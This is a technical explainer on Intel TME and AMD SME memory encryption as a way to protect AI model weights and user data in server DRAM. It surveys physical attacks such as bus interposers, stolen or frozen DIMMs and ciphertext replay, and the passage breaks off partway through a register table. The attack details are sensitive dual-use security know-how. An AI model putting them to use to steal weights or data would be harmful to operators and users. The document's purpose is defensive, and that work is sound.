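# Full-memory encryption with Intel TME and AMD SME: protecting an AI server's DRAM against physical attack

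## What an AI server keeps in memory and who could reach it physically

Full-memory encryption is a hardware feature that encrypts data when a processor writes it to main memory and decrypts it when the processor reads it back. Intel's version is Total Memory Encryption (TME), AMD's is Secure Memory Encryption (SME), and neither requires changes to applications. Both companies built it because main memory has traditionally stored data unencrypted, so anyone with physical access to the chips or the wires leading to them can copy it. On a server that runs or trains an AI model, that data can include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights can run the model without the owner's involvement.

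### Main memory and the path to it

A server's main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), chips that store each bit as a small electric charge and refresh it many times a second. Manufacturers solder the chips onto removable modules, called DIMMs, which plug into sockets beside the processor. AI servers have many of them. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) lists an eight-GPU machine with two Intel Xeon processors and 32 DIMMs, for up to 8 TB of memory. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server, the DGX B300, ships with 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB. This "host" memory belongs to the ordinary processors. The DGX B300's GPUs have another 2.3 TB of their own, which neither TME nor SME encrypts.

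When a program needs data, the processor first checks its caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Caches and DRAM exchange data in 64-byte units called cache lines. If the line a program needs isn't in the caches, the memory controller, the part of the processor that reads and writes DRAM, fetches it. The line travels over the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the DIMMs. The bus and the DIMMs are outside the processor package that holds the caches and controller, so someone who opens the case can touch them.

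AMD and Intel both encrypt data as it leaves the processor for DRAM. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes an encryption engine inside each on-chip memory controller. Intel places its engine in the direct path to the memory buses, so the buses and DIMMs carry only ciphertext, while data in the caches stays in plain text (Intel, 2026).

Disk and network encryption leave data unprotected in DRAM. When a program reads a file from an encrypted disk, the operating system decrypts the blocks and puts the plain text in DRAM, because the processor can only compute on plain text. Data that arrives over an encrypted connection is also decrypted into DRAM. Cloudflare already encrypted its data on disk and in transit when it asked, in *Securing Memory at EPYC Scale* (2020), what would happen to the contents of RAM if someone stole a server from one of its data centres. The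 key that unlocks a software-encrypted disk also normally stays in DRAM while the disk is in use, so someone who copies the memory may be able to decrypt the disk too.

### What host DRAM holds on an AI server

An AI model's weights usually pass through host DRAM before they reach GPU memory. In the process that *UMLoad* (2026) describes, the loading program maps the weight file into its address space, the operating system reads the contents into the page cache (the part of DRAM that holds recently read files), and the program copies them to the GPU, either directly or through a staging buffer. *UMLoad* concerns machines whose processor and GPU share one memory, but the page-cache step is ordinary operating-system behaviour.

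The cached copy of the weights can remain in DRAM after loading finishes, because Linux keeps file data in the page cache until the memory is needed for something else. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up times in the serving program vLLM, measures loading with a warm cache, so the weight files come from DRAM rather than disk. A server with memory to spare could hold a readable copy of its model long after the weights have been loaded onto the GPUs. Transfer buffers hold smaller pieces of data. *DUAL-BLADE* (2026) explains that in one serving system, data moves between GPU and host by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without using the processor cores. These transfers use "pinned" pages, which the operating system may not swap out. A buffer keeps the last data that passed through it until something overwrites it.

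Some AI servers keep part of a model's weights in host DRAM the whole time they run. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports measurements of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has two lookup tables totalling 203 GB, too large to fit comfortably on the GPUs. On a node with four H200 GPUs, the serving process used 223 GiB of host memory, 190 GiB of it for the tables. A generation step for 128 sequences reads under 1 MB from each table, but both tables stay in DRAM in full. Huang and Liu then moved the tables to solid-state disks, which reduced the process's host memory to 34 GiB and, with four disks, increased the time per output token by at most 1.4%. They did this to save memory rather than to protect it, and later filled the freed space with attention cache.

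The attention cache, or KV cache, stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. It is sensitive because it derives from what users typed. *FlashOffloading* (2026) presents a serving design that offloads this entire cache to host DRAM. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports a 33 GB cache for a single 65,000-token document with Llama-3.1-405B.

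Training puts more data in host memory. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes the ZeRO-Offload method, which places the parameters and the optimizer state (the running statistics used to compute each update) in host memory before training begins and performs the updates on the host processor. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a milder variant, in which the GPU performs the update, then sends the optimizer state and the master weights (the authoritative copy of the model) to host memory and fetches them back before the next update. The model therefore returns to host DRAM at every training step. At full precision, the common Adam optimizer needs 8 bytes of state per parameter, or 8 TB for a trillion parameters, which a training cluster divides among many servers.

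The smallest items in memory may matter most. Disk keys, network connection keys and the credentials for the storage system the weights were loaded from take up a few kilobytes at most, but a thief who finds them may not need the copy of the weights in memory.

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 1 TB of weights, which would fill half the default DRAM of a DGX B300. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* describes a model that ships in this form. By November 2026 the leading open-weight model had 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At the same precision, its weights would occupy 2.8 TB, which is more than the default DRAM can hold but within the 4 TB maximum.

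However, a model can be split across servers. According to vLLM, the smallest workable deployment of Kimi K2 with long inputs on H800 GPUs uses 16 GPUs. Its example divides them between two servers, each of which may load only its share of the model. Within a server, the memory controllers spread data across the memory modules. If 1 TB of weights is spread evenly across 32 DIMMs, each DIMM holds about 31 GB, or 3% of the model, in scattered pieces.

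### Four attackers

Whether encryption protects any of this depends on what the attacker can do. Four positions cover most cases.

| Attacker | What they can do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| One-time reader | Read the contents of DRAM as they stood at one moment | A stolen module or server, or a short time alone with a running one |
| Bus watcher | Record the traffic between processor and DIMMs over time | A recording device on the memory bus of a server that stays in service |
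| Bus tamperer | Change, block or replay that traffic | An active device on the same bus |
| Privileged intruder | Run software as administrator, kernel or hypervisor | A remote intrusion or an administrator's account; no physical access |

An attacker who reads the memory only once has to be quick or well prepared, because DRAM gradually loses its contents after the power goes off. Cold slows the loss, which is why Cloudflare lists freezing and stealing DIMMs among the attacks it worried about. Non-volatile modules (NVDIMMs) keep their contents without power, as a disk does.

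Thieves already steal this kind of hardware. Rogelberg (2026), in *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*, reports $725 million in cargo theft in 2025, with the average loss rising from about $200,000 to nearly $275,000 in a year and AI servers and chips becoming an increasingly attractive target. TechRadar's *The memory shortage reaches a ridiculous new high* describes a burglary in South Korea in which the intruder opened two office computers, took four DDR5 memory modules and left everything else. These thefts show that people can get servers and modules past whoever is guarding them, but the thieves wanted goods to resell. A new server on a lorry has no model weights in it, and neither report describes anyone reading data out of stolen memory.

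Rogelberg also quotes a supply-chain security executive who says that criminal rings have penetrated supply chains "at all levels", including drivers and warehouse operators. This matters more for the bus watcher and the bus tamperer, who need to put a device into a server that its owner will keep using. They usually use an interposer, a small board that sits between a DIMM and its socket. A passive interposer lets them record traffic, and an active one lets them alter it.

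Installation can be quick. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes one such attack, TEE.fail, as low-cost and says it takes three minutes, though the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an active interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The attacker needs brief physical access once, and then works entirely through software. *DDRop* describes three ways to get that access. A technician, system administrator or contractor with access to the racks could install the device. Someone in the supply chain could plant it, or swap in a modified memory module, before the server arrives. Or a state could compel the data centre to grant access. The supply-chain route is a particular problem for an operator who relies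 on guards and cameras, because the device arrives with the server.

An attacker with privileged access to the server's software does not need to reach the machine physically. *AMD x86 Memory Encryption Technologies* (Kaplan, 2016), an AMD security architect's talk explaining SME to Linux developers, treats such attacks separately from physical ones. Its examples are an administrator who scrapes a customer's data out of memory or injects code, and a bug in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that lets one customer steal from another. Plain full-memory encryption does not stop these attacks, because the memory controller decrypts data for any software with the right to read a page, and privileged software can give itself that right. A malicious expansion card that reads memory by DMA has to be plugged in, but it belongs in the same group because its requests also pass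 through the memory controller and can come back decrypted.

An attacker can also combine physical access with control of the software. De Meulemeester and colleagues assume an attacker who has an interposer in place and controls the hypervisor and firmware. On a server with only TME or SME, this attacker would have little need for the interposer to steal weights, since the software alone can read them. The combination is useful against stronger protection.

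### Trusted execution environments and attestation

That stronger protection is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature meant to protect a program or virtual machine from the host's own software. *TEE.fail* describes the promise as confidentiality and integrity even when an attacker fully controls the host. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a whole virtual machine run in a TEE. An ordinary VM relies on the hypervisor to keep customers apart. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), AMD's SEV-SNP extends that isolation to protect the VM from the hypervisor as well. Intel's counterpart is TDX.

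A customer who distrusts the host needs a way to confirm that the protection is on. Attestation provides this by having the hardware give a remote party a signed report of what it is running. During launch, trusted firmware computes and signs a measurement, or fingerprint, of the virtual machine's initial memory. The owner compares this fingerprint with the expected one. In the sequence Kaplan and colleagues describe for AMD's original SEV, the owner sends the key to the encrypted disk only after this check succeeds. A model's owner could release the key to encrypted weights on the same condition.

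Plain TME and SME produce no signed report, so a remote customer has only the operator's word that encryption is active. In their basic form they use one key for the whole machine, and the operating system, the hypervisor and every administrator access memory in decrypted form. Kaplan and colleagues describe a use of SME in which the hypervisor encrypts only the guests' memory, so that a rogue administrator with a memory-scanning tool sees ciphertext. This gives little protection, because the hypervisor decides page by page which accesses go through decryption, and an administrator who controls the hypervisor can change those settings.

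Plain memory encryption and confidential VMs share encryption hardware. AMD's SEV uses the same encryption engine as SME, and Intel's TDX uses the multi-key version of TME. Physical attacks on confidential VMs are therefore also evidence about plain memory encryption, at least when they exploit the encryption rather than other parts of the TEE.

The vendors' claims have narrowed over time. In 2016 Kaplan listed probing of the DRAM interface among the attacks that SME and SEV together defend against. After the TEE.fail disclosure, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Both statements are about TEEs, but they are also a warning to operators who rely on SME or TME to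 protect against an interposer.

### From readable to encrypted memory

Before 2016, mainstream servers kept DRAM contents in the clear or merely scrambled. A scrambler mixes the data with a pseudo-random pattern to avoid electrical problems on the bus. It was not designed to keep data secret and does not replace encryption. At the time, only some specialised products encrypted memory in hardware.

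AMD sent the first Linux patches for SME to kernel developers in April 2016, and Kaplan presented SME and SEV together that August. Transparent SME (TSME), a variant that the firmware switches on for all memory, needs no support from the operating system. Cloudflare chose TSME for its AMD servers in early 2020. It had considered the enclaves of the time, which were TEEs meant for small pieces of code, but found that they did not protect against all the physical attacks on its list. Cloudflare wanted to encrypt everything, and noted that it was still waiting for other manufacturers to offer the same.

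By then Intel had published a design but had not released a server chip that implemented it. The first version of the specification dates from December 2017, and support began with the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, whose two-socket models came out in April 2021. A revision of the specification that month added 256-bit keys and a bypass setting that leaves ordinary memory unencrypted while the hardware still encrypts memory assigned to other keys. In August 2022 Intel renamed the multi-key version from MKTME to TME-MK, though some register names still use the old name.

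A firmware update can also disable memory encryption. In June 2026, *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an AMD update had silently disabled TSME on consumer Ryzen processors but not on the Pro models, and that AMD would not say why. Those are desktop and laptop chips, but TSME is a firmware setting on AMD's servers too.

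## How the memory controller encrypts and where the key comes from

When a program on an AI server updates some of a model's weights, the new values stay in a cache line until the cache needs the space for other data. The memory controller then encrypts the line and sends it to DRAM. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), encryption happens here rather than closer to the cores because encrypting on every cache access would be too slow and the design already treats everything inside the processor package as trusted.

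### One cache line on its way to DRAM and back

Both vendors use AES, a standard cipher that works on 16-byte blocks. With a given key, AES encrypts each possible block to a unique ciphertext block, and the same key reverses the step. A 64-byte cache line holds four such blocks. If the controller only ran AES on each block, equal blocks would produce equal ciphertext everywhere in memory. A 4 KB page of zeros would appear in DRAM as the same 16 bytes repeated 256 times, and a thief could learn a lot about the layout of memory without the key.

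AES-XTS, the mode in Intel's processors and AMD's newer ones, avoids this by mixing the address into the encryption. It uses two keys, K1 for the data and K2 for the address. For block j of the line at physical address A, the engine calculates:

```
T_j = E_K2(A) · α^j
C_j = E_K1(P_j ⊕ T_j) ⊕ T_j        for j = 0, 1, 2, 3
```

E stands for AES encryption, P for the plaintext, C for the ciphertext and ⊕ for XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits of two values differ. T is the tweak, which makes equal data at different addresses encrypt differently. The engine XORs it into the block before and after the main encryption step.

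The constant α is an element of the finite field GF(2^128), which defines arithmetic on 128-bit values. Multiplying by α takes very little hardware. The engine shifts the value left by one bit and, if the bit shifted out is a 1, XORs the lowest byte with 10000111. The engine therefore needs to encrypt the address only once to produce all four tweaks.

*XTS mode revisited* (Brož and Sedláček, 2025) provides an open version of this definition because the IEEE standard that contains it was behind a paywall. The paper is about disks, so its formula uses a sector number where a memory controller uses the address of the line. Its worked example encrypts two blocks, one filled with zeros and the other with the hexadecimal byte 88. The first tweak starts with the byte 67. Shifting the tweak doubles that byte to ce, and because a 1 bit was shifted out of the far end, the engine XORs ce with 87 to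 get 49, the first byte of the second tweak. The ciphertexts begin 74 a2 4e b9 and 65 09 3d 6d, and neither shows that its block held one repeated byte.

When the processor needs the line again, the controller fetches the ciphertext and reverses the calculation, with D for AES decryption:

```
P_j = D_K1(C_j ⊕ T_j) ⊕ T_j
```

The controller knows the address before the data arrives, so it can prepare the tweaks while it waits. But it can't start the main decryption step until the ciphertext arrives, as Wang, Kotra and colleagues point out in *Counter-light Memory Encryption*. Encryption therefore slightly delays every read that misses the caches.

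XTS produces ciphertext exactly as long as the plaintext, so an encrypted line of memory fits in the same 64 bytes and the layout of DRAM doesn't change. The US standards institute NIST approved XTS in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), which explains that the IEEE group wanted encryption without any expansion of the data. That requirement left no room for an authentication code, a short value that would reveal tampering.

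Dworkin adds that the IEEE group designed XTS for storage devices, not for data in transit. DRAM is reasonably close to a storage device if an attacker reads it once, but traffic on the memory bus is data in transit, so vendors who use XTS there go beyond its original purpose. NIST has not widened that purpose since. Its *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announces a draft revision, released in September, that still approves the mode for storage devices and clarifies the scope of its use.

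On a server with two processors, a core may need data from memory attached to the other processor. That processor's memory controller reads and decrypts the line, then sends it across a link between the packages. The Intel paper *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025, first published in 2021) notes that this link is exposed outside the package and open to attack. In the paper's design, the link encrypts traffic that belongs to SGX, an Intel TEE, and carries everything else in plain text. On such a machine, TME protects data on the wires to the DIMMs but not on the link between the processors.

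### The same data written again

The formulas determine what someone with access to the DIMMs sees when a program writes the same 64 bytes several times.

| Write | Ciphertext in DRAM |
|---|---|
| Data X to address A | Some value C |
| Data X to address A again | C again, bit for bit |
| Data X to address B | A value with no visible relation to C |
| Data X with one byte changed, to address A | One 16-byte block differs from C, the other three match it |
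| Data X to address A after a reboot with a new key | A value with no visible relation to C |

Making the encryption depend on the address hides repeated data and also protects against an attacker who copies ciphertext from one place in memory to another. With AES-XTS, the controller decrypts the copied block with the wrong tweak and gets noise, whereas without the address dependence the processor would decrypt it correctly. Kaplan and colleagues give protection against such copying as the reason for the tweak in AMD's engine.

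However, the ciphertext depends only on the keys, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext.

### Where the keys come from

On an Intel server, the firmware switches TME on early in the boot process, and a security engine inside the processor derives the key. Intel (2026) clarified the procedure in the April 2026 revision of its *Memory Encryption Technologies Specification*. The engine feeds two inputs into a key-derivation function. One is a chip-specific secret that Intel fuses into the hardware during manufacture. The other, which Intel calls the ephemeral derivation component, changes at reboot.

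Some firmware may keep a copy of the ephemeral component so that the machine can resume from standby with its old key. Someone who found that copy would still need the chip's fused secret to derive the key. Software can't read the finished key, and neither can anyone using the processor's external interfaces.

A second Intel paper from April 2026, *Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, states that the processor can generate the ephemeral value at random or the firmware can supply it (Intel, 2026). If the firmware supplied the same value at every boot, the engine would presumably derive the same key every time. Intel deliberately allows a key to be reused after a power cycle in one case, when a server uses non-volatile memory for data that has to survive. If the random number generator fails when the firmware requests a new key, encryption stays off.

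Each processor in a multi-socket server has its own key, so moving a DIMM to another socket makes its old contents as unreadable as moving it to another machine. TME-MK gives each processor several keys, and the KeyID in the upper bits of the physical address selects one for each page. Each KeyID also has its own tweak key, so the same data at the same address encrypts differently under different KeyIDs, even though the KeyID isn't part of the tweak.

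On AMD systems, the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM controller on the same die that starts before the main cores, creates the key. At each system reset, it draws a new key from a hardware random number generator and places it in dedicated registers. Kaplan and colleagues don't mention a fused secret in this process. Ordinary SME and TSME both get their key this way. The operating system doesn't manage the key in either mode, though in ordinary SME it decides which pages to encrypt.

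With both TME and SME, the key stays inside the processor and normally disappears when the machine loses power. A thief with only the DIMMs has ciphertext, and to decrypt it would have to extract the key from the original processor while it was running.

### Key lengths by processor generation

| Server processors | Mode | Length of each AES key |
|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 7001, 7002 and 7003 | AES-XEX | 128 bits |
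| AMD EPYC 8004 and 9004, and later series | AES-XTS | 256 bits |
| Intel Xeon Scalable, third generation and later | AES-XTS | 128 or 256 bits, depending on the chip and the firmware setting |

XTS is based on an older scheme, XEX. As Brož and Sedláček explain, the original XEX uses one key for both the data and the tweak, while XTS uses two. Because of the second key, XTS with AES-128 uses 256 key bits in total, and XTS with AES-256 uses 512, according to Dworkin.

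AMD moved to 256-bit keys with the fourth generation of EPYC. AMD lists the change in a table of SEV features, and *AMD Secure Memory Encryption "SME" Performance With 4th Gen EPYC Genoa*, from Phoronix, reports it for SME. Asad and colleagues describe a setting in a confidential VM's launch policy that requires 256-bit AES-XTS. Without that setting, the platform may use either key length, even on newer hardware.

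The longer key makes it harder to find the key by brute force, which was already hopeless at 128 bits. It doesn't change a separate limit that comes from the 16-byte block size. Two blocks in different places can by chance have the same value after the first XOR with their tweaks. An attacker who knew the tweaks and could overwrite one of these blocks could then forge the other. Brož and Sedláček estimate the chance of such a match as the square of the number of blocks, divided by 2^128, which is roughly 1 in 2^52 for 4 TB of memory. The real chance is higher because the estimate counts each location once and a server rewrites its memory constantly, but an attacker with access to the memory bus still has much easier options. A 2025 draft of the IEEE standard proposed a limit for each key pair of between 1 and 256 TiB. A large AI server would exceed the lowest value and stay far below the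 highest.

### Determinism, integrity and freshness

AES-XTS encrypts each 16-byte block separately and deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Intel calls this a "codebook" because someone who sees the ciphertext many times can build a dictionary for each block position. Researchers have recovered secrets this way by watching the memory bus. Brož and Sedláček note that the simplest threat model for this kind of encryption is a stolen device, where the attacker gets a single snapshot. Intel likewise limits its confidentiality claim for physical attacks to adversaries who see the ciphertext only once.

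Integrity is the ability to detect altered memory, and freshness is the ability to detect old contents that someone has put back. Suppose the processor writes v1, v2 and then v3 to an address. With integrity alone, a later read that raises no alarm could return any of the three values, but with freshness as well, it can return only v3.

Plain TME, SME and TSME can't detect changes to the encrypted data in DRAM. AES-XTS decrypts any 64 bytes into some other 64 bytes, and the controller has nothing to check the result against. If an attacker flips one bit of ciphertext, the whole 16-byte block decrypts to noise, with about half its bits changed, according to Wang and colleagues. The program receives this noise without warning, but the attacker can't choose which bits of the plaintext change. For this reason, Dworkin rates XTS above NIST's other confidentiality-only modes when nothing else controls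 access to the data.

Old ciphertext is more dangerous because it decrypts correctly. An attacker who has recorded a line can write it back later, and the processor will accept the old data as current. The line's four 16-byte blocks are encrypted independently, so the attacker could also put back just one of them. Researchers have used this lack of a freshness check to attack confidential VMs.

AMD advertises "integrity" for SEV-SNP, and Intel offers a "logical integrity" mode for TDX. Both terms refer to access checks that stop software, such as a malicious hypervisor, from altering or swapping a VM's memory. The checks are inside the processor and can't detect changes made on the DIMM or the bus. Intel's table of protections lists "No" for physical integrity in logical integrity mode. AMD's feature table lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for its EPYC 9006 series, but doesn't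 explain what they are or whether they apply to SME.

### What the first SGX did differently

Intel had already built a processor that provided integrity and freshness. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's technology for enclaves, appeared in its sixth-generation Core chips for PCs. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes the hardware that encrypted enclave memory. Each cache line had a 56-bit counter, which the engine increased with every write. In the notation used above, with v for the counter, the encryption was:

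```
C_j = P_j ⊕ E_K(A, j, v)
```

Because v changed with every write, writing the same data twice to one address gave two different ciphertexts. The engine also calculated a 56-bit authentication tag for each line from the ciphertext, the address and the counter. The tag was essential because, in this mode, an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext.

The counters and tags were too large to keep on the chip, so the engine stored them in DRAM. An attacker could have put back an old line together with its old counter and old tag, and all three would have matched. To prevent this, the engine grouped the counters in eights and protected each group with another tag, which depended on a counter one level up. It grouped and protected those higher-level counters the same way, up to a small set that never left the processor. To put back old data undetected, an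 attacker would have had to put back old counters at every level, including the top one, which they couldn't reach.

Engineers call this structure an integrity tree. Gueron's 2016 conference slides, *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)*, list the sizes of its levels: 96 MB of data, 24 MB of tags and line counters, three tree levels of 1.5 MB, 192 KB and 24 KB, and 3 KB on the chip. If any tag did not match, the engine discarded the data and locked the memory controller until the machine rebooted with new keys.

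Such a read could be slow, because fetching and checking one line took six reads from DRAM if none of the counters were in the engine's small cache, and two if the line's counter was. Gueron ran a benchmark with ten different inputs and measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%. He had chosen a program that fitted entirely into the protected region. Larger programs had to swap pages in and out of it. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) explains that this happened on client chips once an enclave needed more than 128 MB.

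Intel wanted servers to run whole applications in enclaves. Johnson and colleagues considered two ways to enlarge the protected region. Storing more counters on the chip would enlarge it only in proportion to the number of counters. Each extra level of the tree would make it eight times larger, but could add a memory access to every read. If Gueron's layout were scaled up to protect 1 TB of data, the tags, counters and tree would take up about 270 GB of DRAM. Keeping the same number of levels would require about 30 MB of counters on the chip. Four more levels would reduce that to about 7 KB, but a read with no cached counters would then take ten DRAM accesses instead of six.

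Intel dropped the counters and the tree. Server SGX uses the TME-MK engine with a key of its own, and *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* gives its maximum protected memory as 512 GB. Johnson and colleagues are open about the price:

| Protection against physical attacks | Client SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once |
| Integrity | Yes | No |
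| Freshness | Yes | No |

To protect SGX memory against attacks by software, one bit in the error-correction data marks each line that belongs to SGX, and firmware checks at boot that no two addresses in the protected region map to the same memory location.

Intel's reasons were storage and bandwidth, and the storage argument has since weakened. Wang and colleagues review later designs that pack counters more tightly, so that the counters and tree together take up 1.6% to 3.2% of memory. Bandwidth remains a problem for programs that access memory irregularly, because the counters they need are rarely in the cache. When access is regular, caching removes nearly all of the extra traffic. Reading a model's weights in order is a regular pattern, so AI servers might have lost less bandwidth to an integrity tree than databases would. Wang and colleagues' own proposal uses counters to speed up decryption,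 but it has no tree and doesn't detect old data either.

### Intel's optional integrity mode

Some Intel processors offer a partial replacement, TME-MK with integrity. When the controller writes a line, it encrypts the data and calculates a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that depends on a secret key. When it reads the line back, it recalculates the code and compares the two. *TME-Box* (2024), a study that uses TME-MK to isolate parts of a program, notes that the smallest unit this mode can protect is one 64-byte line.

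Intel builds the code from SHA-3, a standard hash function. It covers four things:

- the ciphertext, so that the controller detects altered data
- the tweak, which ties the code to one address and one KeyID, so that the controller detects a line copied from elsewhere or written under another key
- a few status bits, including one that marks memory belonging to a TEE
- a secret MAC key of 128 or 256 bits

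The code is computed without a counter, so an attacker who puts back an old memory line together with its old code passes the check. Intel states that the mode provides no protection against physical replay. It claims only "partial" protection of physical integrity, against attacks across KeyIDs that don't involve replay. The mode also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in DRAM by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows.

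Intel's paper gives the code's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others, and the specification requires at least 29. A random forgery succeeds about once in 268 million attempts with 28 bits, and once in 537 million with 29. For client SGX, Gueron calculated that an attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would need about two million years for one success. At that rate, forging a 28-bit code would take about three days on average. The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on how the software responds to a failed check. The controller returns a fixed pattern and marks the line as "poisoned", or unusable, but unlike client SGX it doesn't lock up the whole memory. A successful forgery would also be of limited use, since AES-XTS would still decrypt the altered block to noise.

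Intel keeps the code short because it has to share space with error-correction data. Server memory modules have extra chips for this data, typically holding 16 bytes for each 64-byte line in DDR5 memory, according to Wang and colleagues. Storing the code there takes no ordinary memory and needs no extra reads, but it leaves 28 or 29 fewer of those 128 bits for correcting errors. Intel acknowledges that this lowers the reliability a server can achieve, which matters on a machine with terabytes of DRAM and training jobs that run for weeks.

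Intel also doesn't allow the mode for the basic TME key. If firmware selects an algorithm with integrity for that key, the processor rejects the setting with a fault, even if the chip lists the algorithm as supported. The specification gives no reason, but one likely explanation is that the basic key covers all memory by default, including lines that nothing has written since boot. Those lines have no valid code, so reading them would trigger false alarms. Gueron's engine had the same problem and needed a special marker for unwritten lines. An operator who wants integrity therefore has to assign pages to other KeyIDs through the operating system or hypervisor, or run confidential VMs under TDX with the mode switched on. Either option gives up the main convenience of plain TME, which needs no changes to software above the firmware.

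## Choosing a mode, switching it on and checking that it is active

On both Intel and AMD servers, the firmware (the BIOS or UEFI software that runs before the operating system) switches on memory encryption at every boot. The operator first has to choose a mode. The modes differ in how much DRAM they encrypt and how much work the kernel or hypervisor has to do.

### The modes compared

| Mode | Who controls it | Keys | Memory it covers | Software that must change |
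|---|---|---|---|---|
| TME | Firmware | One per processor | All DRAM on the processor's own controllers, apart from any excluded range | None above the firmware |
| TME-MK | Firmware sets the number of keys; the operating system or hypervisor assigns them to pages | The TME key and several others | The same, with a choice of key for each page | Operating system or hypervisor |
| TME with bypass | Firmware | Only the additional keys | Only pages that software assigns to an additional key | Operating system or hypervisor; without it, all memory stays in plain text |
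| SME | Firmware permits it; the operating system or hypervisor chooses the pages | One | Pages with the C-bit set | Operating system or hypervisor |
| TSME | Firmware | One | All DRAM, whatever the C-bit | None above the firmware |
| TDX | The TDX module, an Intel program that runs in its own processor mode | One per confidential VM | The VM's private memory | Hypervisor and guest operating system |
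| SEV-SNP | The AMD Secure Processor manages the keys; the guest chooses its private pages | One per confidential VM | The VM's private memory | Hypervisor and guest operating system |

Intel's specification allows TME-MK up to 32,767 keys besides the basic one, and each chip reports its own limit. A hypervisor would typically give each virtual machine its own KeyID. The processor treats one memory location under two KeyIDs as two separate addresses and doesn't keep the cached copies consistent. Before a page changes KeyID, the hypervisor therefore has to remove the old mappings and flush the page's lines from the caches. It then fills the page with zeros under the new key. The guests need no changes.

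Intel offers the bypass setting because some processors access ordinary memory, which uses KeyID 0, faster without encryption. If bypass is on and no software assigns pages to other KeyIDs, the server encrypts none of its memory.

### Which mode suits which server

A bare-metal training node should use TME with bypass off, or TSME. One organisation controls the whole machine, so per-tenant keys would add nothing. Optimizer state, cached weight files and transfer buffers can sit anywhere in host DRAM, so encrypting all of it means nobody has to work out which pages are sensitive. SME can cover the same memory if the kernel sets the C-bit on every page, but it adds kernel settings and device-addressing problems that TSME avoids. It protects a stolen module no better than TSME, because both use the same engine and the same kind of key.

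The same two modes are a sensible default for a virtualized inference host, since they encrypt every guest's memory without changing the guests. Even if each VM has its own TME-MK key, the hypervisor can read a guest's memory in plain text by putting that guest's KeyID in its own page tables, which Intel documents as a normal way to emulate devices. Customers who don't trust the hypervisor therefore need a confidential VM. Per-VM keys add little for an operator who trusts the hypervisor, and the main reason to take on the extra work is the optional integrity mode, which Intel doesn't allow with the basic TME key.

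A server that hosts confidential VMs needs TDX or SEV-SNP, and it should also keep ordinary memory encrypted. A confidential VM shares some pages with the hypervisor and with devices, because neither can use its private memory directly. On Intel, these shared pages can use KeyID 0, which leaves them unencrypted in DRAM if TME bypass is on. On AMD, the hypervisor's key may encrypt them, and this is the SME key when SME is on, according to the Linux kernel's guide to AMD memory encryption. If a VM copies model weights to a GPU through a shared buffer, a thief who takes the DIMM could read the weights in that buffer unless the VM or the host has encrypted them.

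Intel's own test configuration shows how easily an operator could end up with bypass on. For TDX performance tests in December 2022, Intel set TME, TME-MT (the firmware's label for TME-MK), TME bypass, SGX and TDX all to "on". On such a host, the hypervisor and any ordinary VMs use unencrypted memory. This is reasonable if only the confidential VMs hold anything valuable, but if ordinary VMs also run inference, their model weights are readable on the DIMMs.

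On AMD hosts, SEV-SNP needs a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page that the hypervisor might assign to a guest. Linux enables SEV-SNP only if the table covers all of system memory, so on a server with 4 TB the firmware has to reserve about 16 GB for it before Linux starts. *AMD SME and SEV*, Ostrovsky's explanation for Oracle Linux users from the time of the first EPYC processors, states that SEV cannot be used with TSME. Later platforms may behave differently, so an operator who wants both should test the combination on the actual server.

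### Switching on TME and reading the registers

Intel's TME settings are in model-specific registers (MSRs), which hold a processor's configuration. The firmware writes the TME registers early in boot, and the processor then locks them until the next reset. An administrator can read them from Linux but can't use them to turn encryption on. According to conference slides by the firmware company 3mdeb (2025), reading them takes root access and the kernel's `msr` module.

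The steps are:

1. In the firmware menu, enable TME and leave TME bypass off. Enable the multi-key option only if the hypervisor will use it or the server will run TDX. Then reboot.
2. Query the processor's features with the CPUID instruction, using leaf 7 and subleaf 0. If bit 13 of the ECX result is 1, the TME registers exist. This bit doesn't show whether encryption is on.
3. Read the capability register, 981H. Bit 0 means that the chip supports AES-XTS with 128-bit keys, and bit 2 means that it supports 256-bit keys. Bits 1 and 3 are the versions of these with integrity, and bit 31 means that the chip supports bypass.
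4. Read the activation register, 982H, on every socket. This register shows what the firmware actually switched on.

The low half of register 982H contains these fields:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The settings are locked until reset |
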